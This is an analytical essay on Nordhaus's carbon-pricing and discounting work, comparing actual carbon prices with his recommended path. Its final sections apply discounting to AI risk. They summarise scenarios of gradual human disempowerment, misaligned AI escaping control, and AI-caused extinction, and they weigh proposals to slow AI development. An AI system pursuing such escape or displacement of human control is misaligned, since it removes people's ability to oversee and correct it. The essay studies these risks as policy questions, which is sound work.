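Nordhaus's defenders can point to his long record of support for climate policy. Aldy and Stavins date his support for a carbon tax to 1977, thirteen years before Finland introduced the first one, and say that it remained central to his work for over four decades. France 24's *Le prix Nobel William Nordhaus, précurseur de l'économie du climat* (2018) reports that scientists accused him in 2006 of helping defenders of the status quo, but adds that he also wrote articles against climate sceptics' propaganda. He later proposed a "climate club" of countries that would share a carbon price and put tariffs on imports from countries that refused to join. In 2014 he helped design a carbon charge for Yale's campus, according to Business Standard's *William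 Nordhaus, Nobel laureate who put a price on carbon*.

After the Nobel announcement, he said that policy lagged far behind the science and that he had failed to convince his own government, according to Amar Ujala's *जलवायु परिवर्तन का अर्थशास्त्र*. By 2020, governments had introduced or scheduled 51 carbon taxes and permit systems, which would cover about a fifth of the world's emissions, but the United States had neither at the national level.

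This record shows that Nordhaus did not want governments to do nothing. Niskanen could use him to argue for that only by quoting the damage estimate and leaving out the tax. The record is weaker evidence against the charge that he made delay respectable. In 1983 he thought that adaptation would probably be more economical than a fuel tax, and the tax he proposed in 1992 was about $1.40 per tonne of CO2. That would have added less than a cent and a half to the price of a gallon of petrol, by Boyce's rule that each dollar per tonne adds a cent. When an economist recommends a policy that people would barely notice, it is not surprising if politicians conclude that the problem can wait. Still, even that tax would have been more than the United States adopted.

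Goulder describes how even strong support for a carbon tax could contribute to delay. Economists usually compare policies as if they would all start on the same date. This favours a tax over a clean-energy standard that would cost more if both started together but could pass years earlier. Once the cost of waiting is included, the standard may be cheaper. Goulder is criticising the profession rather than Nordhaus, and the criticism would apply even to an economist who used Stern's discount rate.

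Most obituaries of Nordhaus in autumn 2026 described his influence as large and good. *The New York Times* wrote that he had influenced climate policy under several presidents, according to MIT News' *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*. *Nature* went further, writing in its headline, which MIT News' *William D. Nordhaus obituary* reproduces, that his tools had "transformed climate policy". Lint Barrage, who had built the latest version of DICE with Nordhaus, was one of the *Nature* obituary's three authors. Yohe notes that the *Times* had interviewed Robert Stavins, whom he considers an excellent source. Six years earlier, Stavins and Aldy had ended their study of Nordhaus's influence by asking economists to be more modest about how much they affect policy.

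## Whether discounting explains the delay

If governments had delayed because they followed Nordhaus's advice, carbon prices would now be close to the ones he recommended. They are much lower, so something else must have held them down.

### Actual carbon prices and Nordhaus's path

By May 2026 governments had 87 carbon pricing policies in force, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). These policies covered just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 per tonne of CO2 or its equivalent in other gases. Both figures have grown. The average price was $10 in 2016, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record 107bln in 2025*, and only 7% of CO2 emissions carried a price in 2010, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their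 carbon emissions?*

The $21 is an average for schemes in force. Climate Focus' *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* (2025) describes the previous year's figure the same way. The $21 average leaves out the 71% of emissions that carry no price. If those count as zero, the world's average carbon price is about $6.

Nordhaus gave optimal carbon prices for 2005, 2050 and 2100 in his 2006 paper, but none for 2026. If the price rises at a steady rate between his first two figures, it reaches about $9.80 per tonne of CO2 in 2026 in 2006 dollars, or about $16 in today's dollars.

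| | Price per tonne of CO2, in roughly today's dollars |
|---|---|
| Actual average in 2026, priced emissions only | $21 |
| Actual average in 2026, all emissions | $6 |
| Nordhaus's 2006 path, price for 2005 | $8 |
| Nordhaus's 2006 path, price for 2026 | $16 |
| DICE-2023 path, price for 2026 | $75 |

(The last figure assumes that the model's price of $50 for 2020 rises by 2.6% a year before inflation, as it does at a constant discount rate of 4%.)

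Twenty years after Nordhaus called for a modest start, the world's average carbon price is less than 40% of the price he recommended for today. It is even lower than the price he recommended for 2005.

The $6 average also overstates how much governments have done, because they price only some emissions. The first cuts in any industry are cheap, and many of them don't happen where emissions are unpriced. If every industry and country has the cost curve in DICE-2023, a price of $21 on 29% of emissions cuts the total about as much as a price of $3 on all of them.

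Nordhaus added in a footnote that economists should revise his carbon prices for later years as they learned more. A government that kept following his advice would therefore have raised its carbon price as DICE changed. By the 2023 version, the recommended price was about twelve times the actual average.

Governments did less than Nordhaus recommended, and following his advice cannot explain that shortfall. It could explain only why they didn't go beyond his path to Stern's. In dollars, the gap between the two paths is much larger than the shortfall, since Nordhaus's carbon price for 2005 was $4.67 and Stern's was $85. But governments that refused to charge even $4.67 had some other reason, which would presumably have kept them from charging $85 as well.

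Carbon prices are only part of climate policy. The World Bank's figures leave out fuel taxes, efficiency standards and clean energy subsidies, as well as the fossil fuel subsidies that work against them. The shortfall is less certain when measured by emissions. Nordhaus's 2006 path put emissions 6% below their no-policy level in 2005 and 14% below it in 2050, which implies a cut of roughly 10% now. Nobody can observe the no-policy level, but standards, subsidies and cheap solar panels may together have achieved that cut. If so, governments have caught up with his 2006 emissions path, by more expensive means than he wanted, but are still well short of his later ones.

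### What one country gains by acting

A tonne of CO2 does damage all over the world, but the country that prevents it pays the full cost. A government that cares only about its own people therefore has a reason to let other countries cut emissions, which economists call free-riding. This can lower a country's carbon price by as much as switching from Stern's discount rate to Nordhaus's.

Suppose a country bears 5% of the world's climate damage. At Stern's $85 per tonne, its own loss from each tonne is $4.25. If it counts only that loss, it will choose a lower carbon price than the $4.67 that Nordhaus recommended for the world.

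| Share of world damage the government counts | Carbon price at Stern's $85 | Carbon price at Nordhaus's $4.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $85 | $4.67 |
| 14% (roughly the US share under the EPA's 2017 method) | $12 | $0.65 |
| 5% | $4.25 | $0.23 |
| 1% | $0.85 | $0.05 |

The discount rate still matters to a government that counts only the damage to its own country, because the carbon price it would set is the global estimate multiplied by its country's share of the damage. But for a country that bears 5% of the damage, replacing Nordhaus's estimate with Stern's raises that price by only about $4 a tonne, or about 4 cents on a gallon of petrol. Even using Stern's estimate, such a government would set a lower price than Nordhaus recommended for every country if its own country bore less than 5.5% of the damage.

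Every country would gain if all agreed to cut emissions. Suppose twenty identical countries each suffer 5% of the damage from emissions, and each can prevent one tonne for $10. A country that acts alone pays $10 to avoid $4.25 of damage, and loses $5.75. If all twenty act, each pays $10 and avoids $85 of damage, for a gain of $75. But a country that stays out while the other nineteen act gains $80.75, because it avoids nearly as much damage and pays nothing.

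A lower discount rate raises the estimated damage from each tonne of emissions, which changes which cuts countries would make without an agreement. Suppose 20 countries share the damage equally. If each tonne did $300 of damage, a country would avoid $15 of its own loss by cutting a tonne, so it would make a $10 cut without an agreement. It still wouldn't make cuts that cost between $15 and $300 on its own, even though they would benefit the 20 countries as a group.

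American politicians publicly gave a version of this reason when they objected that Kyoto exempted large developing countries. Nordhaus evidently took the problem seriously too, since he designed his climate club to make staying out expensive.

But free-riding predicts even less action than governments have taken. At the DICE-2023 price of about $75, a free-riding country that bears 5% of the damage would charge less than $4, but the average price on priced emissions is $21. Some governments must care about harm abroad or have other motives, such as cleaner air or revenue. Carbon pricing raised more than $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016, according to the World Bank. Free-riding is a good explanation of the low world average price but a poor one of why some countries charge far more than others of similar size.

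### Companies and elections

Within each country, a carbon price takes a lot from a few companies and gives a little to a great many people, some of them not yet born, so the companies have more reason to organise. The industry studies quoted in Congress and the State Department's memo about Kyoto are evidence that they did, though neither proves that lobbying decided the outcome. Their motive didn't depend on the discount rate, because the owner of a coal mine, for example, loses money soon after a carbon tax begins.

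Elections give politicians a further reason to put off costs. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) cites Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both cut public pensions but scheduled the deepest cuts to begin more than a decade later. Climate policy has the opposite timetable, with costs before the next election and most of the benefits long after it.

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield 2024) cites two studies that support this account. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters do not reward politicians for preparing for disasters, and that politicians spend too little on preparation as a result. In a three-year panel study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians give priority to the short term if they believe that citizens want them to. But elections are frequent in every democracy, including those that adopted carbon prices early,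 so short electoral terms alone can't explain why some countries acted and others did not.

### Whether voters discount the future

Politicians may be right that voters care less about distant benefits. If so, governments could act as if they had a high discount rate even when economists have not recommended one.

Jacobs and Matthews tested this in February 2008 with an online experiment on 1,067 American adults. Everyone read a short brief saying that Social Security, the public pension programme, would eventually run short of money, forcing the government to raise taxes and cut benefits, and that a reform would prevent this through smaller sacrifices starting immediately. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the trouble would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years, and therefore how soon the reform would help.

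On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the reform was 0.40. Support was 0.10 lower when the payoff was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away, about the same as the difference associated with having a college degree. An economist who discounts at 5% a year would value the later payoff at less than a fifth of the earlier one. The respondents seem to have been less impatient than that, although support for a plan is not the same as a valuation of its payoff.

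They also did not reason like investors. In some versions of the brief, later payoffs were larger, so the reform earned the same 2.9% a year however long people had to wait. The larger payoffs made no detectable difference to the effect of delay. People disliked waiting but seemed not to consider what they would earn by it, which is central to Nordhaus's argument about returns on capital.

Jacobs and Matthews concluded that the main cause was distrust of government. When the brief offered no reassurance that the reform would work, moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18 points on a 100-point scale among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. The delay had no detectable effect among people who trusted the government more.

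The evidence for this result is thin. Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the government may also have differed in other ways. They first tried a standard three-question trust scale and found no effect. Only answers to the question about waste made a difference, and only when Jacobs and Matthews asked people whether they would pay rather than whether they supported the reform. They also told some respondents, chosen at random, that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely changed respondents' confidence in it.

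Their published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), adds a second survey from summer 2008. The article attributes the effect largely to doubts that policies will work and that later politicians will keep their promises, and reports little evidence of impatience. However, a later experiment in Finland did not find that political trust changed how people responded to delay.

Barnfield studied much longer delays. In April 2023 he asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of imaginary policies that would save lives. The policies differed at random in their cost, the number of lives saved and how long they took to pay off, up to a century. People over 55 were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if it paid off in 100 years rather than 10. But the number of lives mattered more than the date. Respondents much preferred saving 100,000 people in the distant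 future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes.

Barnfield found that support for a policy declined steadily as its benefits came later, with no sharp drop once they fell beyond a respondent's likely lifetime. Such a drop would be expected if people discounted the future out of selfishness. Parents also answered much like people without children. He suspects that people doubt distant promises, as Jacobs and Matthews argued, but his experiment did not test this. Respondents also chose between two policies that somebody else would pay for, which is easier than accepting a tax.

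*A tragedy of the horizons* examines support for carbon taxes directly, and its results fit ordinary impatience better. Support was highest for a tax that would start a few years later. People also preferred the distant, ambitious goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 to halving emissions by 2030. A separate measure of how heavily each person discounted the future accounted for much of this pattern.

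The studies may disagree because they postponed different parts of a policy. Jacobs and Matthews postponed the benefits, which gives people more reason to doubt that they will arrive. Postponing the tax lets people put off a cost they fully expect to pay, so distrust is a less likely motive, and some may just want time to replace a car or a boiler. Voters could be both impatient about costs and sceptical about benefits, in which case a government that wanted to please them would make large promises for 2050 while charging them very little now.

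Nordhaus's parameters are not needed to explain any of this. If voters doubt that the benefits will arrive, lowering δ in DICE won't reassure them. Giving them a benefit soon is more promising. In *A tragedy of the horizons*, an immediate carbon tax became politically feasible when the government returned the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

Dong and colleagues tested whether public patience is related to climate policy by comparing the social cost of carbon implied by citizens' preferences in 76 countries with measures of each country's policy. Countries with a higher implied cost tended to have higher carbon prices in 2024. The implied cost also correlated in the expected direction with the gap between each country's climate pledge for 2030 and its projected emissions.

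Public opinion did not fit so well. In countries with higher values, people were if anything less willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and less supportive of a carbon tax. Dong and his co-authors suggest that these answers may express frustration with government policy. The correlation with carbon prices may also have little to do with patience, since rich countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden have high values in this study and can better afford carbon prices. In either case, the study compares citizens' preferences, so it doesn't show how economists' advice affected governments.

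### How the advice could still have slowed policy

Nordhaus could have influenced governments even if they fell short of his path. Politicians rarely adopt an expert's number in full. If they typically settle for 40% of whatever economists recommend, a recommendation nine times as high would produce a carbon price nine times as high. If voters or lobbyists impose a fixed limit on the price, a higher recommendation would not raise it. The average carbon price in 2026 is compatible with both.

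A low recommended carbon price also makes delay look cheap. Nordhaus's optimal policy would have prevented 6% of the roughly 30 billion tonnes of CO2 the world emitted in 2005, or 1.8 billion tonnes. Valued at $4.67 a tonne, those cuts would have avoided about $8 billion of damage and cost perhaps $3 billion. Skipping the first year of the policy would therefore have cost the world about $5 billion, or 0.01% of its consumption. With Stern's δ in the same model, the price is nine times as high and the cuts are several times as deep, so a year's delay costs tens of times as much.

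A high discount rate could most plausibly help to explain why governments did less than even Nordhaus wanted by making the gains from acting look small. A minister who expected to lose votes over a petrol tax would not have needed much of an excuse to forgo a gain of 0.01%. Governments need not have followed Nordhaus's advice, only absorbed the impression that little was at stake. Niskanen told Congress almost exactly that in 1997, although he relied on Nordhaus's damage estimate rather than his discount rate.

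Politicians may also have used Nordhaus's work selectively. Aldy and Stavins describe two National Academies committees that he led. One recommended in 1999 that the government keep supplementary national accounts for nature. The other reported in 2013 on how the tax code affected greenhouse gas emissions and pointed out its inefficiencies. For political reasons, the government adopted neither committee's main recommendations. Politicians could thus ignore Nordhaus's calls for action and still quote him to justify waiting, which would make his work a respectable excuse for delay rather than its cause.

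It is harder to argue that such advice weakened climate targets, at least long-term ones. European leaders endorsed a limit of 2 °C in 1996, and almost every government accepted a similar limit in Paris in 2015. In the 2017 version of DICE, warming on the optimal path reached 3.5 °C by 2100. Governments promised much more than Nordhaus recommended, and then did less. His advice may have affected the short-term measures meant to meet those targets, since the relevant part of his path was a low carbon price for the next few years.

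### If Nordhaus had used Stern's rate

If Nordhaus had used a δ of 0.1% in 1992 and kept η at 1, his first optimal price would have been about $13 per tonne of CO2 instead of $1.40, assuming the effect was as large as in his 2006 runs. Economists might then have testified for a much higher tax.

It is hard to find an American decision that a lower discount rate, and the higher carbon value it implies, would have reversed. A campaign about jobs defeated Clinton's energy tax, the Senate voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto, and Hahn and Ritz found little sign that carbon values changed agencies' decisions. A higher value would have mattered more for rules such as the Clean Power Plan, but a president who wanted to repeal that plan could also change the value.

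The Stern Review and the EPA's 2023 estimates have since given governments advice based on lower discount rates, which allows a rough test of whether discounting explains the delay. No national carbon price followed in the United States, and the next administration withdrew the EPA's carbon value within two years. Two years is too short for a fair test, but the episode shows that a low discount rate does little to protect a policy when its opponents win an election.

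Comparing Britain and the United States provides evidence against the view that the official discount rate was decisive. The British Treasury's standard rate was slightly higher than the rate used to calculate the central US carbon value, yet Britain passed a binding climate law and the United States did not. Britain's target-based carbon values also show that a country can act early without first agreeing on a discount rate.

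A lower rate would probably have had a small effect in any one year, though it might have added up over three decades, because early demand for clean technology lowers its cost for later buyers. Even a few more wind and solar programmes in the 1990s could have made renewable power cheap sooner. But governments did not necessarily need a lower rate to justify supporting clean research. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, immediate support could be worthwhile even at Nordhaus's later δ.

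### What would count as evidence

Economists cannot observe how governments in the 1990s would have responded to different advice, but they could study governments whose advice differed for reasons unrelated to climate politics. A finance ministry sometimes lowers its discount rate for all public spending, as Britain's did in 2003. If the advice matters, projects that cut emissions should become more common afterwards, especially those that pass a cost-benefit test at the new rate but would have failed at the old one. A comparison between countries would have to allow for income and fossil fuel production, and for the possibility that governments choose a low rate because they already want to cut emissions.

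An experiment could better isolate the effect of the discount rate. Researchers could describe the same climate policy to a group of officials, with its benefits discounted at 1.4% for half the group and 5% for the other half, and ask what carbon price or target they would support. They could also test whether the source's respectability matters by telling some officials that the lower rate came from a government review and others that it came from a campaign group. Archives could provide evidence about past decisions if they contain drafts in which officials weakened a target after seeing a discounted estimate.

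The critics' published case rests on weaker evidence, such as Niskanen's testimony and the use of DICE in federal carbon values. The experiments by Jacobs and Matthews and by Barnfield tested voters, and Sheffer's panel concerns what politicians believe about voters. None of these studies compares officials who received different discount rates. Schelling looked at policy on subjects from crime and health care to the environment and national defence, and Aldy and Stavins quote his general impression of "how little difference economic analysis appears to make in most important policies".

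## How discounting would bear on a gradual loss of human influence to AI

Some AI researchers argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI systems take over the work that now makes people necessary. Like climate change, this would be a slow harm with no market price, though it might arrive much sooner. A government that followed Nordhaus's approach to warming would start with modest measures and tighten them later.

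### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe from AI in which no system has to seek power. Most other accounts involve a sudden event, such as a powerful system escaping human control. The paper starts from two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People deliberately steer these institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

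In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI systems may take business from competitors that keep people in charge. As more companies follow, less income goes to workers, and the economy responds less to what they want. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, which speeds up the replacement.

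Governments would come to depend less on their citizens too. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue can already ignore their citizens more than those funded by taxes, and a government funded by AI profits would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer need people who might refuse an order. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Ideas that badly harmed their followers used to die out with the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

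A remedy for one of these losses can make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people who have lost their wages can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Each of these steps brings an immediate benefit, such as cheaper goods, quicker public services or less crime, so none of them looks like a disaster. GDP rises, and people may be richer than ever while they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, and humanity could eventually die out.

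A loss of influence need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

### Whether everyone would lose influence

The main criticism is that influence would pass to a few people rather than to machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson points out that people who stop earning wages can still own things. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, whom governments can tax. Most citizens might lose their influence this way, but the heads of the leading companies and governments would keep theirs.

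Davidson thinks those leaders' AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing something other than what people wanted, for the leaders to lose control as well. Leaders with honest AI advisers would see the danger coming and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned system could be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

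This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose, but most people still would. Someone who lives on wages and owns almost nothing loses her influence whether it passes to machines or to a few hundred shareholders. A government that weighs costs and benefits for all its citizens should count that loss. Davidson's point about good decisions is harder to answer, because some of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear could turn out to be improvements. Nordhaus and Stern, by contrast, agreed that warming was harmful overall and argued about how much to do about it.

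Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they include the processes that reinforce a loss of influence but leave out those that would oppose it, such as political movements and open conflict. This criticism is fair, and organised resistance could change the outcome, but it can also fall short. Climate campaigners have been active for decades, yet the world's average carbon price is still below the one Nordhaus recommended for 2005.

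### When the loss begins and how long it lasts

Nobody knows when such a loss would begin. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slow ones, in a world where AI already matches human abilities. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern passed a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Neither source offers a reliable forecast, since Critch's figure is a personal guess and Sahoo's come from a short workshop paper, but they make 15 years a reasonable assumption for an illustration.

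The following table applies the present-value formula from climate economics to such a loss. It assumes, for now, that the loss has a known dollar value. None of the papers on disempowerment contains these figures.

| Loss | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once, in 15 years | $812,000 | $481,000 | 1.7 |
| $1 million, once, in 100 years | $249,000 | $7,600 | 33 |
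| $1 million a year for 50 years, from year 15 | $29.5 million | $9.2 million | 3.2 |
| $1 million a year forever, from year 15 | $58.8 million | $10.1 million | 5.8 |

The choice between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's matters little for a single loss 15 years away. Someone who accepts Nordhaus's higher rate still values the loss at nearly half its full amount, so discounting would be a weak reason to ignore it.

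The discount rate matters more if the loss is permanent. The wait before the loss begins accounts for a factor of only 1.6 in the roughly sixfold difference in the last row, and the length of the loss accounts for the rest. At 5%, a permanent loss counts for only about 10% more than one that ends after 50 years. At 1.4%, it counts for twice as much as the 50-year loss. Kulveit and colleagues are most worried that people could never regain their influence, and a 5% discount rate gives that part of their argument almost no weight.

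### What fast growth does to the discount rate

Stern's 1.4% rate is based on consumption per person growing by 1.3% a year, but economists who model advanced AI often assume much faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, uses 30% a year in its main scenario. In the Ramsey equation, faster growth raises the discount rate through the ηg term. With Stern's own δ and η, growth of 10% a year gives a rate of about 10%, twice Nordhaus's. A loss of $1 million in 15 years is then worth about $236,000 today, or about $19,000 with growth of 30%.

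Applied mechanically, the equation therefore gives less weight to AI's later harms the more AI raises economic growth. But the equation uses average consumption, and those who lose influence may not share in that growth.

Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year for 15 years while the share of income that goes to wages falls from 60% to 6%. Average income more than quadruples, but total wages fall by 58%, or about 5.6% a year. For people who live entirely on wages, Stern's parameters give a discount rate of about minus 5.6%, so an extra dollar in 15 years is worth more than two dollars today. These numbers are invented, but if Davidson is right that AI would concentrate wealth, a discount rate based on average income would be wrong for most of the population.

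A government could prevent this by taxing the owners of AI and sharing the proceeds. The high discount rate would then be right for money, but that wouldn't mean people's influence over the government should be discounted at the same rate.

### What a say in government is worth

A wage doesn't measure the bargaining power workers have because they are needed, and a vote cannot legally be sold, so it has no market price. When a company replaces its managers with AI, its accounts show the lower costs but not the managers' loss of authority. A cost-benefit test that includes only what people buy and sell would therefore count most steps towards disempowerment as gains.

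Asking people what they would pay to keep their influence has its own problems, because their answers would depend on their incomes, which might be falling. Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture largely determines what people want. People who had grown used to AI systems making decisions might say they would pay very little, and an economist might take this as evidence that they had lost little.

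Human influence is easier to measure than to price. Researchers could track the share of GDP that goes to labour, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or how often laws become too complex for people to understand without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for human agency from 0 to 1, but concedes that someone must first decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests to include.

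If an economist did put a price on human influence, the result would depend heavily on how fast that price rose. Sterner and Persson's reasoning about nature implies that influence should become more valuable relative to goods as goods become more plentiful. If its value rises in proportion to income and η is 1, the price increase cancels the ηg part of the discount rate and leaves only δ, so even fast growth would not make the moral dispute over δ irrelevant. A permanent loss that begins in 15 years then has about 45 times as much weight at Stern's δ of 0.1% as at a constant δ of 3%, compared with about six times in the table, where the yearly loss stayed at $1 million.

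A government could avoid the pricing problem by setting limits directly, as Nordhaus suggested for the climate. Kulveit and colleagues list such limits, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets, but expect them to work mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

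### Whether later generations could still act

Nordhaus's gradual path depends on richer future generations taking over the work. They can do this with climate change because warming does not usually stop a government from taxing carbon. But people who lost influence to AI could also lose the ability to correct that loss, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as one of its distinctive dangers.

Suppose a dollar buys as much protection of human influence in 15 years as it does today, and leave aside any harm in the meantime. A government that waits and invests the dollar at 5% will have $2.08, so waiting is worthwhile if it has at least a 48% chance of still being able to act. If the investment earns only 1.4%, the chance has to be at least 81%. If the price of protection doubles over those 15 years, a government that earns 5% needs a 96% chance.

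Regaining human influence could well become harder over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how each gain in efficiency makes people more dependent on AI, until turning the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. An army that relied on automated defences could not remove them without exposing the country to attack. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues for passing such laws before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. On this view, a small tax now could be worth more than a large one later, because later governments might not want to impose it.

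Davidson argues for waiting, because a danger that develops slowly gives people time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to respond. He would rather work first on sudden takeovers and coups, where there may be no second chance. If better knowledge halves the cost of protection, a government that earns 5% needs only a 24% chance of still being able to act to justify waiting. The argument seems sound for measures that nobody yet knows how to design, but it is weaker for preserving powers that governments already have, such as the ability to tax AI companies or inspect what their systems do, because these may be much easier to keep than to recover.

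Davidson also describes how his own conclusion could fail. In the most plausible scenario he could construct, people who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify their behaviour and become "short termist", claiming not to care what happens in 20 years. Anyone who took δ from observed behaviour, as Nordhaus did, would measure a higher rate as people lost interest in the future, and that rate would appear to justify doing less. A rate based on moral argument would be less exposed to this, though the people making the argument would belong to the same culture.

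### Nordhaus's warning about the distant future

A low discount rate also has dangers in this case. Nordhaus warned that Stern's near-zero δ would put today's decisions on a "hair trigger". He gave the example of a 10% chance of a tiny loss of income from 2200 onward. At conventional discount rates, removing that risk would be worth only 0.0002% of current income, about a ten-thousandth of its value under Stern's parameters. He feared that a low rate could also lead to preventive wars, including some over "speculative futuristic technologies three centuries ahead".

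His warning applies only partly to AI. A loss that begins in 15 years would start well within the period that governments normally plan for, but the claim that it will be permanent concerns centuries that nobody can forecast. If the value of influence rises in proportion to income, a permanent loss at Stern's δ has about twenty times the weight of one that lasts 50 years. A 5% chance of a permanent loss would then count for as much as the certainty of a 50-year loss, so a small change in an untestable guess about permanence could dominate the calculation.

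The example of war is also less far-fetched than it was in 2006. Some proposals for cooperation between the United States and China on AI rely on each side threatening to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. A planner who gave enormous weight to a permanent loss could justify carrying out such a threat on weak evidence.

This gives a reason to prefer measures that would also be worthwhile if the loss proved temporary. Requiring companies to report which decisions they delegate to AI, for example, costs far less than banning the systems and would help later governments judge whether the danger is real. It doesn't justify a 5% discount rate, which makes permanence nearly irrelevant even if the evidence for it is good.

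### What economists would pay to avoid extinction

Economists have done more work on the risk that AI kills everyone than on a loss of human influence. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. According to slides by Jones (2025), the answer depends heavily on η, falling from 33% when η is 1 to 2% or less when η is 2 or 3.

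The difference comes from how much people gain by getting richer. With η at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so decades of rapid growth justify a large risk. With a higher η, people who are already rich gain little from more goods and would rather live longer to enjoy what they have. A higher η usually favoured waiting in the climate models, but it favours caution in this model because the danger is that there will be no descendants.

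AI could also save lives. If it halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even a society with an η of 3 should accept a 25% risk of extinction, because people care about their total risk of dying, not whether AI or cancer kills them. Any policy that slows AI to protect human influence has to count the patients who would die during the delay.

How much to spend on safety is a separate question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American officials place on preventing one death. So avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even when he gave future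 generations no weight. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches an even higher figure with a discount rate of 3%. Its planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of it.

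These results weaken the idea that only people with a near-zero δ should worry about AI. If the danger is death within two decades, ordinary concern for people now alive is enough to justify large spending. But the argument doesn't extend to disempowerment. As Gilson (2026) reports, both of the worst cases Jones considers end with AI wiping out humanity. If everyone stays alive and prosperous but loses their say in how society is run, the loss is zero in a calculation based on avoided deaths.

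### The proposals to slow AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

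A higher discount rate can strengthen or weaken the case for a pause, depending on whether the pause delays the loss of influence or prevents it. If a two-year pause only postpones a permanent loss from year 15 to year 17, it reduces the present value of the loss by about 3% at a rate of 1.4% and 9% at 5%, so someone who discounts heavily gains proportionally more from the delay. If the pause gives people time to prevent the loss altogether, the case for it is stronger at the lower rate.

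Suppose AI would bring benefits worth $1 million a year forever from year 15, but might cause a permanent loss of influence valued at the same amount each year. A one-year pause gives up the first year of benefits. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least about 1.4 percentage points at a discount rate of 1.4%, or 4.8 points at 5%. With growth of 10% and Stern's parameters, the required reduction is about 9 points, unless the value of influence rises with income too. If influence is worth a tenth as much as the benefits, these figures are ten times as high. Nobody has good estimates of how much a pause would lower the risk, and that uncertainty could easily matter more than the choice between 1.4% and 5%.

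Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and at intermediate levels either outcome can last. A lower discount rate makes restraint easier to sustain because the firms care more about the future profits a disaster would destroy.

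In the equations, the discount rate does not affect the comparison between permanent restraint and a permanent race that starts level with safety, provided the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. For example, if profits would grow by 10% a year under racing and 5% under restraint, both firms do better under restraint at any discount rate whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year. The discount rate does affect the comparison if the risk increases as firms get further ahead, because the greatest danger then comes later.

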